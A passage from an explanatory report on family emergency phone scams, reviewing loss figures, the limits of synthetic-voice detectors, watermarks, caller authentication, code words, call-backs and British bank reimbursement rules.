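Canadian figures are higher for a much smaller population. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre, which takes reports of fraud by phone as well as online, recorded more than C$9 million (about US$7 million) in losses to emergency scams in 2022, up from about C$2.4 million in 2021. The United States has almost nine times as many people, so the same rate there would mean about $60 million a year. The Canadian centre probably hears about a larger share of cases, since Canadians are unlikely to be so much easier to deceive than Americans. If so, the $25 million estimate for the United States looks low. The centre believes that only 5% to 10% of fraud victims come forward.

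The Canadian increase also came before easy-to-use voice cloning services reached the general public in early 2023. Losses to this fraud can therefore nearly quadruple in a year with little use of voice synthesis, so a similar jump today would be weak evidence that callers had started using it.

In Australia, the best-known fraud of this type uses text messages rather than voice calls. A parent gets a text beginning "Hi Mum", supposedly from a child whose phone is lost or broken, and is then asked for money. The consumer regulator, the ACCC, counted more than 1,150 victims in the first seven months of 2022, with losses of A$2.6 million (about US$1.8 million). The messages usually describe an unpaid bill rather than a kidnapping, so the parent has less reason to panic. They still brought in enough money that fraudsters may see little reason to clone a voice.

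### Harm without a payment

Loss totals miss much of the harm, because a mother can spend ten minutes believing that a man is about to kill her daughter and lose no money if she discovers the fraud in time. Jennifer DeStefano lost no money, so her case adds nothing to the totals. According to Quartz, about four in five people who reported an impostor scam to the FTC in 2025 had lost no money, though most of those attempts were surely less frightening than a kidnapping call.

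Gallup measured emotional harm only in households that had lost money. Of the respondents in these households, 73% said the scam had damaged their mental health or wellbeing, including 28% who called the effect very negative. When somebody else in the household was the victim, 65% still reported harm to themselves. Interviewees said they felt violated or betrayed, and one woman blamed herself for losing money that her former husband had trusted her with.

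Family emergency scams could cause more distress than the average scam, since the victim suffers both fear during the call and the loss afterwards. But most of Gallup's respondents had experienced other kinds of scam, such as fake shops or job offers, and part of their distress came from financial hardship. The 73% figure therefore may not apply to people who heard what they thought was their child screaming.

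Fraud can also endanger victims' lives. During an FBI operation in 2024 that warned 4,323 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, agents referred 42 of them to a specialist for suicide intervention. Those victims had often lost their savings over months, so the rate of about 1% does not apply to a scam that lasts an afternoon.

No survey appears to have examined how people fare after a fake emergency call, whether or not they paid. Such a survey could also include the imitated person, who may feel guilty about a call they had no part in, and anyone else who heard it, like DeStefano's 13-year-old daughter. It would not need to establish whether the voice was synthetic, because an actor's screams cause the same fear.

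## How software detects synthetic voices

Detection software estimates from the sound of a recording whether a machine produced the voice. The best detectors make fewer than one error in a hundred on standard laboratory tests, but some of them do no better than guessing on clips from social media. Family emergency calls are likely to be difficult too, because the distress audio lasts only a few seconds, carries strong emotion and arrives over a phone line. Most alarms from even a very accurate detector would be false, because so few calls contain a cloned voice.

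### From sound to score

All current detectors have two main parts, according to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026). The first turns a stretch of audio, often about four seconds long, into features, which are numbers that describe the sound. The second, a classifier, uses the features to score how likely the voice is to be synthetic. The software flags the recording if the score is above a threshold.

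Engineers chose the features used in older detectors, such as the amount of energy in each frequency band. Many newer detectors take their features from a large speech model trained on real recordings, typically by filling in missing stretches. A classifier then learns which features point to a fake from examples labelled real or fake. The best entries in recent competitions combined several sets of features or several classifiers.

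Most detectors look for small flaws in the waveform rather than odd wording or rhythm, which makes them fragile. In some test collections, the real recordings had longer silences at the beginning and end than the fakes, so classifiers learned to tell them apart by the silence. Others relied on stretches of perfect digital silence in the fakes, and researchers could evade them by adding noise or the faint sound of an empty room. Some detectors made more errors on a familiar generator after researchers changed minor details, such as the random numbers it started from.

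Some researchers train the software mainly to recognize real speech and flag anything that differs, so that it can catch voices from unfamiliar generators. However, it may also flag a real person sobbing into a phone, because sobbing differs from ordinary speech.

### Equal error rate

A detector can miss a fake or wrongly flag real speech. Raising the threshold, the score above which it flags a clip as fake, reduces false alarms but lets more fakes through. Suppose a detector scores ten real and ten fake clips from 0 to 100, with higher scores for clips that seem more synthetic. The real clips score 3, 8, 12, 15, 21, 27, 34, 41, 58 and 72, and the fakes score 38, 46, 63, 70, 76, 81, 85, 90, 94 and 97.

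| Threshold | Real clips wrongly flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 50 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 75 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

At a threshold of 50, both error rates are 20%, so the equal error rate is 20%. Random guessing would give 50%. Researchers can use this measure to compare detectors without choosing a threshold, but anyone using a detector has to set the threshold in advance. If the calls differ from the recordings used to set it, the detector may flag far too many calls or far too few.

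### Laboratory recordings and real ones

Many studies test detectors on recordings from ASVspoof, a series of research competitions. In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on one ASVspoof collection, on an existing set of English clips of public figures, and on a new collection of their own. The new collection has 24,529 clips of 180 public figures in 14 languages, from seven platforms including YouTube, TikTok and X. One detector, XLSR-AASIST, had an equal error rate of 0.15% on the ASVspoof recordings, 7.25% on the English clips and 49.40% on the new collection. The other ten had equal error rates between 40% and just over 50% on the new collection.

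At the threshold the researchers used, XLSR-AASIST classified only 27% of the new clips correctly. About 26% of the clips were fake, so labeling every clip fake would have been almost as accurate. The researchers counted some clips as fake because the speaker said something wildly out of character. A few of those labels may be wrong, but probably not enough to explain the low accuracy. Old training data explains part of it. Training the same detector on a more varied collection lowered its equal error rate to 27.65%, which is still too high for screening calls.

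Other results are better. A detector in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) correctly classified 94.5% of clips in 2026 and 95.5% in 2021, beating human listeners by more than 20 percentage points both times. But its accuracy was only about 84% on audio from diffusion models and from generators that produce audio token by token, two designs common in recent voice cloning. Commercial detectors may be more accurate than the published ones. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a company's paper about its own first-place ranking, cites an October 2026 post by the leaderboard's operator with a headline stating that 13 systems had cleared 95%.

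Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, reanalysed one strong detector's results on more than 160 voice generators. Errors were fairly low for generators released up to 2022 but rose sharply for those from 2024. The detector had more trouble with meetings, interviews and social media clips than with audiobooks, which suggests it may also struggle with phone calls.

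Berisha and colleagues argue that collecting more data cannot solve the problem, because each new condition can combine with all the others. Ten kinds of phone, ten kinds of background, ten compression methods and ten generators make 10,000 combinations, and an eleventh generator adds another 1,000. The argument is strongest if a detector needs examples of nearly every combination, but Li and colleagues got better results by improving the training data, which suggests that a detector can learn something from related combinations. Still, a fraudster needs only one combination that the detector misses, so Berisha and colleagues recommend using detectors to flag suspicious audio for further checks, not to decide on payments.

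### Emotional speech

Most detection research uses neutral speech read aloud, as *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out. For *AffectDF*, Mahapatra, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 260 hours of neutral, happy, angry, sad and surprised speech from 21 synthesis set-ups. A detector called XLSR-Mamba had an equal error rate of 0.20% on ASVspoof recordings from 2019 but 29.78% on this collection.

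The researchers' breakdown by emotion gives little support for their conclusion that emotion badly weakens detectors. All six detectors trained on the 2019 recordings did better on sad speech than on neutral speech. XLSR-Mamba, for example, had an equal error rate of 21.42% for sad speech and 28.52% for neutral speech. The newer generators in the collection probably explain more of the decline than the emotion does. Training on emotional fakes was not a reliable remedy, since it raised XLSR-Mamba's error rate on the same collection to 41.60%. That training set contained only four speakers, so a more varied one might work better.

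Changes of emotion may affect detection more than sadness itself. In *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, Chen and Koppisetti (2026) of the detection company Reality Defender tested seven detectors on clips in which the speaker's emotion changed partway through. They set each detector's threshold on clips with a steady emotion and kept it fixed. For fakes based on monologues from online videos, the share that the detectors missed rose by 9.7 to 25.3 percentage points.

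In a collection of two-person conversations, two older detectors also wrongly flagged real clips more often when the emotion changed, by 18.6 and 24.4 percentage points. The effect was strongest when speakers became more agitated, so a real daughter who starts calmly and then breaks down could set off such a detector. But other detectors reacted in the opposite way, and most of the seven detectors were already doing worse than guessing on these conversations. All seven were trained on the 2019 recordings, so a detector trained on newer data might behave differently.

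The flaws that Nallaguntla and colleagues found in converted emotional speech seem to be fading. On single vowels in surprised speech, the software was 75% to 90% accurate with the older of the two conversion systems, but only 70% to 79% accurate with the newer one. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each speech sound, emotion and system, an advantage that a general detector would not have on a phone call.

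### A few seconds on a phone line

Many detectors analyse three or four seconds of audio at a time, so a sentence of pleading may be long enough for them to score. A cry of "Mom!" is too short. In their tests, Li and colleagues had to repeat short clips until they filled about four seconds.

Finding a short fake inside a longer conversation is a separate problem. For *Zero-Shot Temporal Localisation of Audio Deepfakes in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (2026), researchers replaced about three seconds of a real meeting with a clone of the same speaker's voice. One program wrongly flagged 1.7% of the audio in unaltered meetings, or about one second per minute. The false-alarm rate was about 28% on a set of artificial conversations, although the researchers attribute part of that to a labelling problem. The program also misplaced the boundaries of the fakes by about 3.5 seconds, which is longer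 than the distress audio in some calls.

In a family emergency call, the cloned voice soon gives way to a supposed lawyer or kidnapper, whose voice may be real. Some detectors average their scores over a whole recording, so five seconds of cloned pleading in a ten-minute call would contribute less than 1% of the average. The software would need to judge each stretch of the call separately and give its warning at once. *SENTRY* (2026) also argues that a useful defence has to reach a decision in the first seconds of a call, whereas most detection now happens afterwards.

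The effect of phone transmission varies widely. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech*, ran the same tests on two detectors and two watermarking systems. A watermark is an inaudible signal that a generator adds to its output so that software can recognise it later. The figures below are equal error rates in percent.

| Change to the recording | SSL-AASIST (detector) | AASIST (older detector) | Timbre (watermark) | AudioSeal (watermark) |
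|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Background noise | 1.73 | 17.84 | 1.31 | 2.91 |
| Room echo | 4.41 | 35.49 | 0.00 | 57.08 |
| Trimming | 8.15 | 19.56 | 0.00 | 37.50 |
| Noise reduction | 11.61 | 17.18 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Opus compression | 27.55 | 36.27 | 17.35 | 47.38 |
| Shift in pitch | 48.36 | 66.12 | 52.62 | 47.30 |

Background noise hardly affected the newer detector, but noise reduction, which many phones apply automatically, affected it more. Opus, a compression method common in internet calls, raised its error rate to 27.55%. An ordinary internet call should do less harm, because the researchers chose the compression strength at random from six settings, three of which were below the 6 kilobits per second at which Opus normally starts. In a second test collection, about 85% of the recordings had already passed through phone lines or similar channels, and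 SSL-AASIST's error rate was 0.84%, so a phone line alone does not necessarily make a good detector fail, at least when the generators are old.

*Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) compared a classifier that used 36 features with one that used only four, all describing the lowest resonance of the voice. Phone-style compression raised the first classifier's equal error rate from 9.5% to 23.5% and the second's from 17.0% to 22.9%. The four-feature classifier was more stable, but hardly more accurate on compressed speech.

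Neural codecs, a newer way to compress speech, may also make detection harder. They use the same kind of software as many voice generators, so real speech can acquire the flaws that detectors look for. According to *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), these codecs often cause severe drops in detection even when the speech still sounds good. King expects that such codecs may take over in internet calls, in which case a detector that treats their traces as proof of synthesis would flag ordinary callers.

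### Sobs, screams and children's voices

No published study appears to have tested detectors on sobs or screams. The collections of emotional speech contain sad and angry sentences, not wordless crying. Many of the cues that detectors have learned probably come from speech sounds that a sob does not contain. A detector might therefore miss a synthetic sob, or it might flag a real one because its training data included so few.

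Children's voices also seem to be untested. *Speech DF Arena* (2025), which presents a public leaderboard of detectors, warns that smart devices record children and that fraudsters could exploit the recordings, but it does not test detectors on children's voices. Results for adults may not apply to children. The four features that Sukhdeve and colleagues selected describe the lowest resonance, which is much higher in a small child than in a man. A classifier trained on adult voices could therefore label a real six-year-old's voice as fake. Researchers could check this by running existing detectors on real and synthetic recordings of children.

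If the caller plays a stock recording of a real woman screaming or baby crying, a perfect detector will classify the sound as human.

### Comparing the caller with the real relative

Speaker-verification software compares a caller's voice with a stored sample, so it could in principle check whether a caller is the target's daughter. But a clone imitates the characteristics the software measures. Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, gave two practising forensic voice examiners recordings that were genuine, fully synthetic or genuine apart from one synthetic sentence. The examiners could still find support for synthetic speech coming from the same speaker, even when they had considered that it might be synthetic.

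The comparison could also wrongly reject a real relative, such as a daughter crying on a stranger's phone, even when a calm clone would pass. Yang and colleagues warn that stored voice profiles reflect recording conditions as well as the speaker, and that systems that do very well on matching recordings may do much worse on others.

Even when police have a recording of the call, a detector's score may not establish how the voice was made. Malinka and colleagues argue that examiners should use these scores only if someone has tested the detector under conditions like those of the case, and should otherwise call the recording's origin inconclusive. Nobody seems to have tested a detector this way on synthetic sobbing over a phone line.

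### Why most alerts would be wrong

Suppose one call in 10,000 uses a clone, and a detector catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of real calls. In 10,000 calls, it would catch about one clone and raise about 100 false alarms. More exactly, the probability that an alert is right is

$$P(V \mid A) = \frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx \frac{1}{106}$$

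If one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice and a detector wrongly flags 1% of real calls, somebody who gets five calls a day would see about 18 false alarms a year and receive a cloned call once every five or six years. By the time a cloned call came, they would probably have stopped paying attention to the alerts.

The true share of calls that use cloned voices is unknown and probably lower. If it were one in 100,000, only about one alert in 1,050 would be correct. Catching more clones would barely improve that rate, because even a detector that caught them all would raise just as many false alarms. If one call in 10,000 used a clone, the detector could wrongly flag only about one real call in 10,500 for half its alerts to be correct.

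Researchers rarely have enough real recordings to measure such a low rate. *FEND* (2026) tests software for telling human from synthetic voices on calls. It sets thresholds to flag 1%, 2% or 5% of the human recordings and deliberately goes no lower. With 1,324 human test clips, a limit of 0.5% would have allowed only about six false alarms, too few for a reliable estimate. Allowing six false alarms at a rate of one in 10,500 would have required about 63,000 clips. Sun and colleagues also cite a comparison in which several published detectors flagged real speech as synthetic more often than human listeners did.

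A phone could reduce false alarms by running the detector only when an unknown caller asks for money. If one such call in 100 used a clone, about half the alerts would be right. But this rule would miss a caller who spoofed a relative's saved number.

Another option is to let the software abstain. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) describes a monitor that detects audio unlike the detector's training data. With the monitor, the share of fakes that passed as real without any warning fell below 1%, but the detector made fewer decisions on its own. That may suit a bank whose staff can review the doubtful cases, but a grandmother on the phone has nobody to review them for her.

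An accurate detector would classify live performers, like those in the court cases, as human. If the phone then displayed "real voice", the target might be more likely to pay.

### Watermarks and companies' own classifiers

Watermarks avoid some of these problems because the software looks for a signal deliberately added to the audio. The two systems that Wu and colleagues tested, Timbre and AudioSeal, made no errors on unaltered recordings, including speech from generators not used in training. Timbre was just as accurate after room echo, trimming and noise reduction, while AudioSeal failed badly on echo and trimming. Opus compression made both less accurate, and neither could withstand a modest change of pitch, which a fraudster can make with ordinary audio software.

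The researchers put one watermark on the fake recordings and a different one on the real ones, then tested whether the software could tell the two apart. A real voice on the phone carries no watermark, so the software has to decide whether a watermark is present. The study's error rates may not apply to that task.

A missing watermark proves little, because the speaker may be human, the signal may have been lost on the way, or the generator may never have added one. Anyone running an open model on their own computer may be able to switch the watermark off. King describes watermarking as mature but says it is hard to know how widely companies use it. To detect watermarks, a phone would need software that recognises each company's signal.

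A company can instead train a classifier on the output of its own generator. This is easier than general detection, and King expects speech from a known commercial system to be readily detectable. Meta said it had built a highly effective detector for its speech model Voicebox, but it withheld the model because of the risk of misuse. Such a classifier can help a company investigate a recording sent to it. However, a negative result suggests only that the voice did not come from that company's generator, and phone-line compression may hide the traces here too.

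### Protecting recordings before anyone clones them

Some tools alter a recording before its owner publishes it, so that cloning software extracts the wrong voice. Early versions add faint noise, which they choose by solving

$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert E(x+\delta) - E(x) \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty < \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the recording, $\delta$ is the added noise, and $E$ is the cloning system's speaker encoder. The tool makes the encoder's summary of the voice as wrong as possible while keeping every sample of the noise below the limit $\varepsilon$. The noise can still be audible, and it may not work against other encoders because the tool optimised it against only one.

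*CLEARMASK* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool, ClearMask, that alters speech without adding noise. It removes a few frequencies that strongly affect the summary's input, changes the texture of the sound and adds a carefully chosen echo. The tool tunes the last two changes against several encoders at once because its user cannot know which one a fraudster will use. A faster version, LiveMask, protects calls and online meetings with a delay of milliseconds.

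Wang and colleagues tested the tools on five voice synthesis models, including commercial services. They report that clones of protected speech failed to fool speaker-verification software or human listeners, even after attempts to remove the protection. But a fraudster can try several models, including ones released after the tools, and keep the best result. King is unsure whether a related tool, RW-VoiceShield, could offer universal protection.

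The main weakness of altering recordings to prevent voice cloning is that families would need to protect every published recording. Scammers can still use years of old videos, and a school or friend may post new ones. Altering recordings also does nothing against scammers who use actors, stock screams or generic synthetic voices.

### Reading the conversation

Scam-detection software on a phone can analyse what the caller says instead of how the voice sounds. It looks for patterns such as a sudden arrest, a demand for secrecy and a request for cash. This works equally well against a clone, an actor and a recording, and it can continue after a supposed lawyer takes over the call. Phone-line distortion matters less as long as the software can still recognise the words.

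Google began offering such a feature on some Pixel phones in 2025. It analyzes calls on the phone itself, which protects the user's privacy, and users have to switch it on. At launch it did not run on calls from saved contacts, so a caller who spoofed the daughter's number might have avoided it. It does not protect older people who use a landline.

Timing is also difficult because the opening sobs contain few words, and the software may need to process the demand for money before it can recognise the scam. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) addresses this by analysing the speech as the call unfolds. A warning a few minutes into the call could still help a grandparent who has to drive to the bank, but may be too late for a parent who can transfer the money from the phone in seconds.

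Fraudsters can also reword their scripts to avoid the patterns, for example by moving the request for money to a second call. The base-rate problem remains, because a real call about a crash or an arrest contains many of the same words. A false alarm could lead a parent to hang up on a child who needs help.

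## Checking a caller and stopping a payment

A target who hears sobbing on the phone can find out whether a relative is in trouble without deciding whether the voice is real. The simplest way is to hang up and call the relative. Families can also agree on a code word, and banks can question or delay a payment. These checks work against clones, actors and stock recordings. The evidence for them comes mostly from individual cases, and no experiment or field study appears to have measured how often a code word or a call-back stops a family emergency scam.

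### Calling back

A call-back tests whether the relative answers on a number that the target already had. Faking the number on an incoming call does not redirect outgoing calls. A fraudster who makes a daughter's name appear on her mother's screen therefore cannot answer when the mother calls her back, unless the fraudster has stolen the daughter's phone or hijacked her number. On some landlines, a caller who doesn't hang up can keep the line open, so it is safer to call back from another phone.

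Jennifer DeStefano learned within minutes that the call was a scam because someone else reached her daughter. Deborah Del Mastro didn't call her own daughter until after she had paid. Cases like these can't show how often checking prevents a loss, because people who check at once and lose nothing rarely make the news.

The difficulty is getting a frightened person to make the call. A mother who thinks a kidnapper will hurt her daughter if she hangs up has good reason to stay on the line, but she may still be able to text her daughter or show someone nearby a note. In the Princeton case, the victim's wife had already reached their daughter, but he was declining her calls. A text saying their daughter was safe might have reached him.

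LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at an independent living facility in the northeastern United States. Many said they would check an emergency call by contacting their family directly. One said they would ask the caller who else in the family knew about the emergency, and then ring that person. A second relative can help when the first doesn't answer, and may be calmer because they haven't heard the crying.

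Some participants pointed out that calling the relative fails if nobody picks up. People miss calls because they are asleep, driving or at work, but the parents of the Chinese students in Australia took their children's silence as proof of a kidnapping. If the relative doesn't answer, the target can ring the jail, hospital or police station that the caller named, using a number from its website.

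### Code words

A family code word is a secret that a real relative should know, so the target can ask a caller for it. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* advises families to share the word in person, memorise it and ask for it when a relative calls in distress, especially if the call involves money.

The closest thing to a field test is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), a study of seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. The researchers found the combination of voice and number highly persuasive. After the calls, participants said they saw code words as the only immediate defence, but the study did not test whether a code word would have stopped the scam. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (Oommen and Sharma,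 2026) describes a family that adopted code words after a neighbour lost $15,000 to a fake emergency call. This suggests that the family found code words practical, but it does not show that they prevent fraud.

A panicked target may forget to ask for the agreed word. Research on a similar check in encrypted internet calls shows how haste can make it fail. In some of these systems, both people compare a short code to make sure that nobody is intercepting the call. *Stress Testing Social Media Authentication Ceremonies of End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2026) cites work by Shirvanian and Saxena in which attackers succeeded 30% to 40% of the time because people compared the codes too hastily. Those people had no reason to panic, but their task was less familiar than asking for a word, so the parallel with a scam call is loose. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, offers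 a practice call on its website, Stay Safe Online, in which an AI voice may cry or yell. Nobody appears to have tested whether the practice helps people during a real call.

The target may also get no chance to ask for the code word. Del Mastro heard only a few words before the voice cut off. She could have demanded that the man get the code word from her daughter, but a real kidnapper might refuse too. Code words suit grandparent scams better, because the supposed grandchild usually talks briefly. Even then, the caller can claim to have a concussion or that a police officer is listening. If half of all targets remembered to ask, and half of those held firm against an excuse, a code word would stop only a quarter of the calls.

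A correct answer is much stronger evidence than a wrong one. Suppose a real daughter in distress would give the right word 70% of the time and a fraudster 1% of the time. The right word then multiplies the odds that the caller is the daughter by 70. A wrong answer or none multiplies them by about 0.3, which is 30% divided by 99%. A mother who started at even odds would still think there was a 23% chance that her daughter was on the line, so she would still need to call back.

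Infants cannot use a code word, and a four-year-old may forget it or tell other people. A person with dementia may not remember that a code word exists, so it may fail both when they are the target and when a caller imitates them. For these families, involving another relative in approving large payments may be more useful.

A family's code word can also leak. If the family shares it by text or email, anyone who gets into the account can read it. A target may blurt it out ("Aren't you going to say 'pineapple'?"), and a caller can try to get it by pretending to test the target first, so the person who receives the call should ask for the word and never supply it. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor who studies how voices persuade people, told Arshad that only two people should know each word. That limits the damage from a leak, but a grandmother with six grandchildren would have to remember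 six words.

Phones might eventually do some of this automatically. *CallShield* (2026) proposes authenticating callers through the audio of the call. But a grandson who has lost his phone and borrowed a stranger's would presumably fail this test, even though he might really need help.

### Questions only the relative could answer

Asking a caller a personal question needs no preparation. One woman in LaRubbio and colleagues' focus groups described a caller who was surprised that his "grandma" did not know his name. When she said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, he hung up.

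A fraudster who has researched the family would have passed that test. Oommen and Sharma interviewed a blind woman who gives false answers to the security questions on her accounts, because the true ones could be in obituaries or public databases. The name of a first pet or a mother's maiden name is therefore a poor thing to ask a caller for. Something recent and trivial, such as what the family ate on Sunday, is harder to look up, although a real relative in shock may not remember it.

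Participants in the focus groups considered code words and personal questions a strong protection. But LaRubbio and colleagues point out that the target has to suspect something before asking, and better clones may make suspicion less likely. A family can avoid relying on suspicion by asking for the code word or a personal answer whenever a caller requests money, however genuine the voice sounds.

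### What caller authentication proves

American phone companies use a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN to make caller numbers harder to fake. The company that puts a call on an internet-based network attaches a digitally signed record of the caller's number, and the company that delivers the call checks that nobody has altered the record. The FCC, the American telecommunications regulator, describes three levels of attestation in its *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking in CG Docket No. 17-59* (2025).

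| Level | What the signing company vouches for |
|---|---|
| A | It knows its customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number |
| B | It knows its customer but has not confirmed the right to the number |
| C | It passed on a call that began elsewhere, for example abroad |

Even an A rating concerns only the customer's account and number, and doesn't identify the speaker. A thief using a daughter's phone would get an A, and a fraudster calling from a number registered in his own name could too. The customer may also be another phone company that resells the service, so the signing company may not know who the caller is. Some phones display a checkmark for A-level calls, and the FCC warns that people might take it as a guarantee that the call is not a scam.

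A missing checkmark also means little. In August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature and 33.8% had an A, according to data from hundreds of phone companies in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). Signatures are missing partly because they don't survive on older networks. In 2025, the largest American carriers signed 85% of the traffic between them, but the figure for smaller carriers was 17.5%, according to TNS (2026), a company that sells call-identification services.

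The system also relies on phone companies to be honest and careful. TransNexus found that the ten signing companies with the highest share of robocalls (automated calls) gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. Across all companies, robocalls made up 1.6% of A-level calls and 7.8% of C-level calls, so a call's level gives some indication of whether it is a robocall. But family emergency scams usually involve live callers, so these figures may not apply to them.

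In 2025, the FCC proposed requiring companies whose calls trigger a checkmark to transmit a verified name as well, and barring callers abroad from displaying American numbers. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) proposes stricter conditions for each level, and the FCC's accompanying summary includes a requirement to block unauthenticated calls. The proposed ban on displaying American numbers from abroad could matter most for this fraud, because many of the call centres are in other countries. Groups that already have couriers in the United States could respond by getting an accomplice to register a number there.

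### The cost of ignoring calls

Since caller ID proves so little, many people don't answer unfamiliar numbers. In Truecaller's 2026 survey, 82% of respondents said they had ignored important calls or texts in the past year because they feared a scam, up from 59% in 2024, Lindberg reports. Truecaller sells call screening, and its respondents reported far more scam losses than Gallup's, so the true national rate may be lower. A 2021 First Orion survey cited by the FCC found that 78% of consumers had missed an important call in the previous month because they did not answer an unidentified number. First Orion also has a commercial interest, since it sells a service that displays businesses' names when they call.

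The focus groups are small, but no such interest is behind them. One participant didn't answer unknown callers, on a grandson's advice that anyone with something important to say will leave a message. Others had missed urgent medical notices by ignoring unknown callers.

A real emergency can look much like the fraud. The call may come from a hospital, a police officer or a stranger's phone. A son who has crashed the car may cry, make little sense, ask for money and beg his mother not to tell his father. If she never answers unknown numbers, she may miss his call. Answering and then checking takes a few minutes, but a short delay in sending money seldom matters, because an ambulance crew will treat him before anyone pays and a son in custody can usually wait an hour. A real kidnapping is the hardest case, but she still has good reason to get someone to call the police from another phone.

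### Blind people and phone warnings

Blind people lose more than most by ignoring phone calls. Oommen and Sharma interviewed 16 blind and low-vision Americans about proving their identity to government services. Several relied on the phone because websites required selfies or photographs of documents, which they could not easily take. One had nevertheless stopped answering unknown numbers after an attempted fraud. Another worried that voice cloning would make the phone, the channel she could use, the least trustworthy one.

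*Uncovering Human Traits in Determining Real and Spoofed Audio* (2024) found that blind and sighted listeners were about equally accurate at telling real audio from fake, though each group had its own strengths. Blind people therefore can't count on sharper hearing to protect them either.

Most phone warnings are visual. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (Sharevski, Evans and colleagues, 2024) cites an evaluation of 56 call-blocking apps, none of which worked with assistive technology. It also found that a "Scam Likely" label can stop a screen reader from reading out the caller's number. If the label is wrong, a blind person may reject a genuine call that a sighted person would have recognised.

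The researchers tested spoken warnings by making fake scam calls to 36 legally blind and 36 sighted people. The calls were about interest rates or Social Security numbers and included a request to press 1. Participants heard no warning, a short warning or a longer warning that described the scam. Only two people pressed 1, both of them blind participants who had heard the longer warning. One had trouble with a screen reader, and the other wanted to waste the scammer's time.

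The researchers conclude that the warnings work, but the experiment cannot show that they prevented anything, because nobody pressed 1 with or without a warning. People did find the spoken warnings clear and useful. The test call was also a recorded offer of a lower interest rate, which is much easier to resist than a crying daughter. Blind people can already use call-backs and code words, which need no screen, provided that the relative's number is easy to dial by voice or touch.

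### What banks can do

Bank staff have not heard the crying, so they may notice that the caller's story makes no sense. But they depend on what the customer tells them, and callers like the one who phoned Sharon Brightwell tell the target not to say what the money is for, so a customer who is asked may give a rehearsed answer. Staff might learn more by asking whether someone has just phoned about a relative or told the customer to keep a secret.

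Under the Banking Protocol, staff at British bank branches call the police when they suspect that a customer is being defrauded. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, cites the scheme as a success. It also reports that a specialist police unit funded by the banks prevented more than £273 million ($366 million) in theft in 2025, but that figure doesn't measure the Banking Protocol's results and includes other kinds of fraud.

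Banks can limit or delay electronic payments. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A hold gives the target time to reach the relative, which is most useful when the caller wants the transfer before the call ends, as in South Korea. However, a demand for 500,000 won may be too small to look suspicious. Limits at one company also do little if the target pays through several, and Del Mastro wired her money from several locations.

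British banks also check whether the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account. This catches a caller who claims the account belongs to the customer's son, but not one who says the money must go to a lawyer and gives the real name of the person whose account the fraudsters are using.

### Reimbursement in Britain

Since October 2024, British banks and payment companies have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending money from their accounts. The sending and receiving companies each pay half. They can deduct up to £100 from a claim and need not pay more than £85,000 ($114,000), which is far more than most family emergency callers demand. They can also refuse claims from customers who were not careful enough. Britain remains the only country to require such refunds, according to Seers of Reuters.

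The rule has returned more money to victims, though the figures depend on which losses they include. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims recovered 88% of the money in qualifying claims, or £316 million, in the first 18 months. About 301,500 of the 438,300 claims qualified. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, also counted other losses and found that the share refunded rose from 54% to 65%. Individual companies' rates ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because they recorded cases differently.

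Frontier also found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower in the year after the rule began than in 2023, but Seers reported that losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. The two findings are compatible because Frontier counted scams by when they happened, while the banks' figures count cases by when the bank closed them. Many cases closed in 2025 involved investment scams from before the rule.

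It is less certain that the rule caused the fall, because the rule applied to every company at once and left no comparison group. Frontier notes that fraud fell most at the companies where it had been highest, which fits the idea that the prospect of paying refunds made them improve their controls. But companies with unusually high fraud in one year would tend to have less the next year anyway. Companies did tell Frontier that the rule was an important reason they invested in prevention.

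The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* states that there is no evidence that guaranteed refunds have made customers reckless, which some critics had predicted. Companies rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, although that rate also depends on how strictly they apply the test. The refund rule is unlikely to make people careless if they have never heard of it, and in the regulator's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims*, 71% of victims were unaware of it. About half had not tried to get their money back.

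Most of these victims had fallen for purchase scams, such as fake online shops, so the results may not apply to calls from supposed relatives. The rule also covers only transfers between British accounts. It would protect a British parent who answered a "Hi Mum" text with a bank transfer, but it would not have helped the Perkins, who paid through a bitcoin terminal, or Del Mastro, who wired money abroad. It also does not cover cash handed to a courier. Frontier Economics found signs that some fraud may have moved to payments outside the rule, and callers who already use couriers could easily make the same switch.

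### Intercepting couriers

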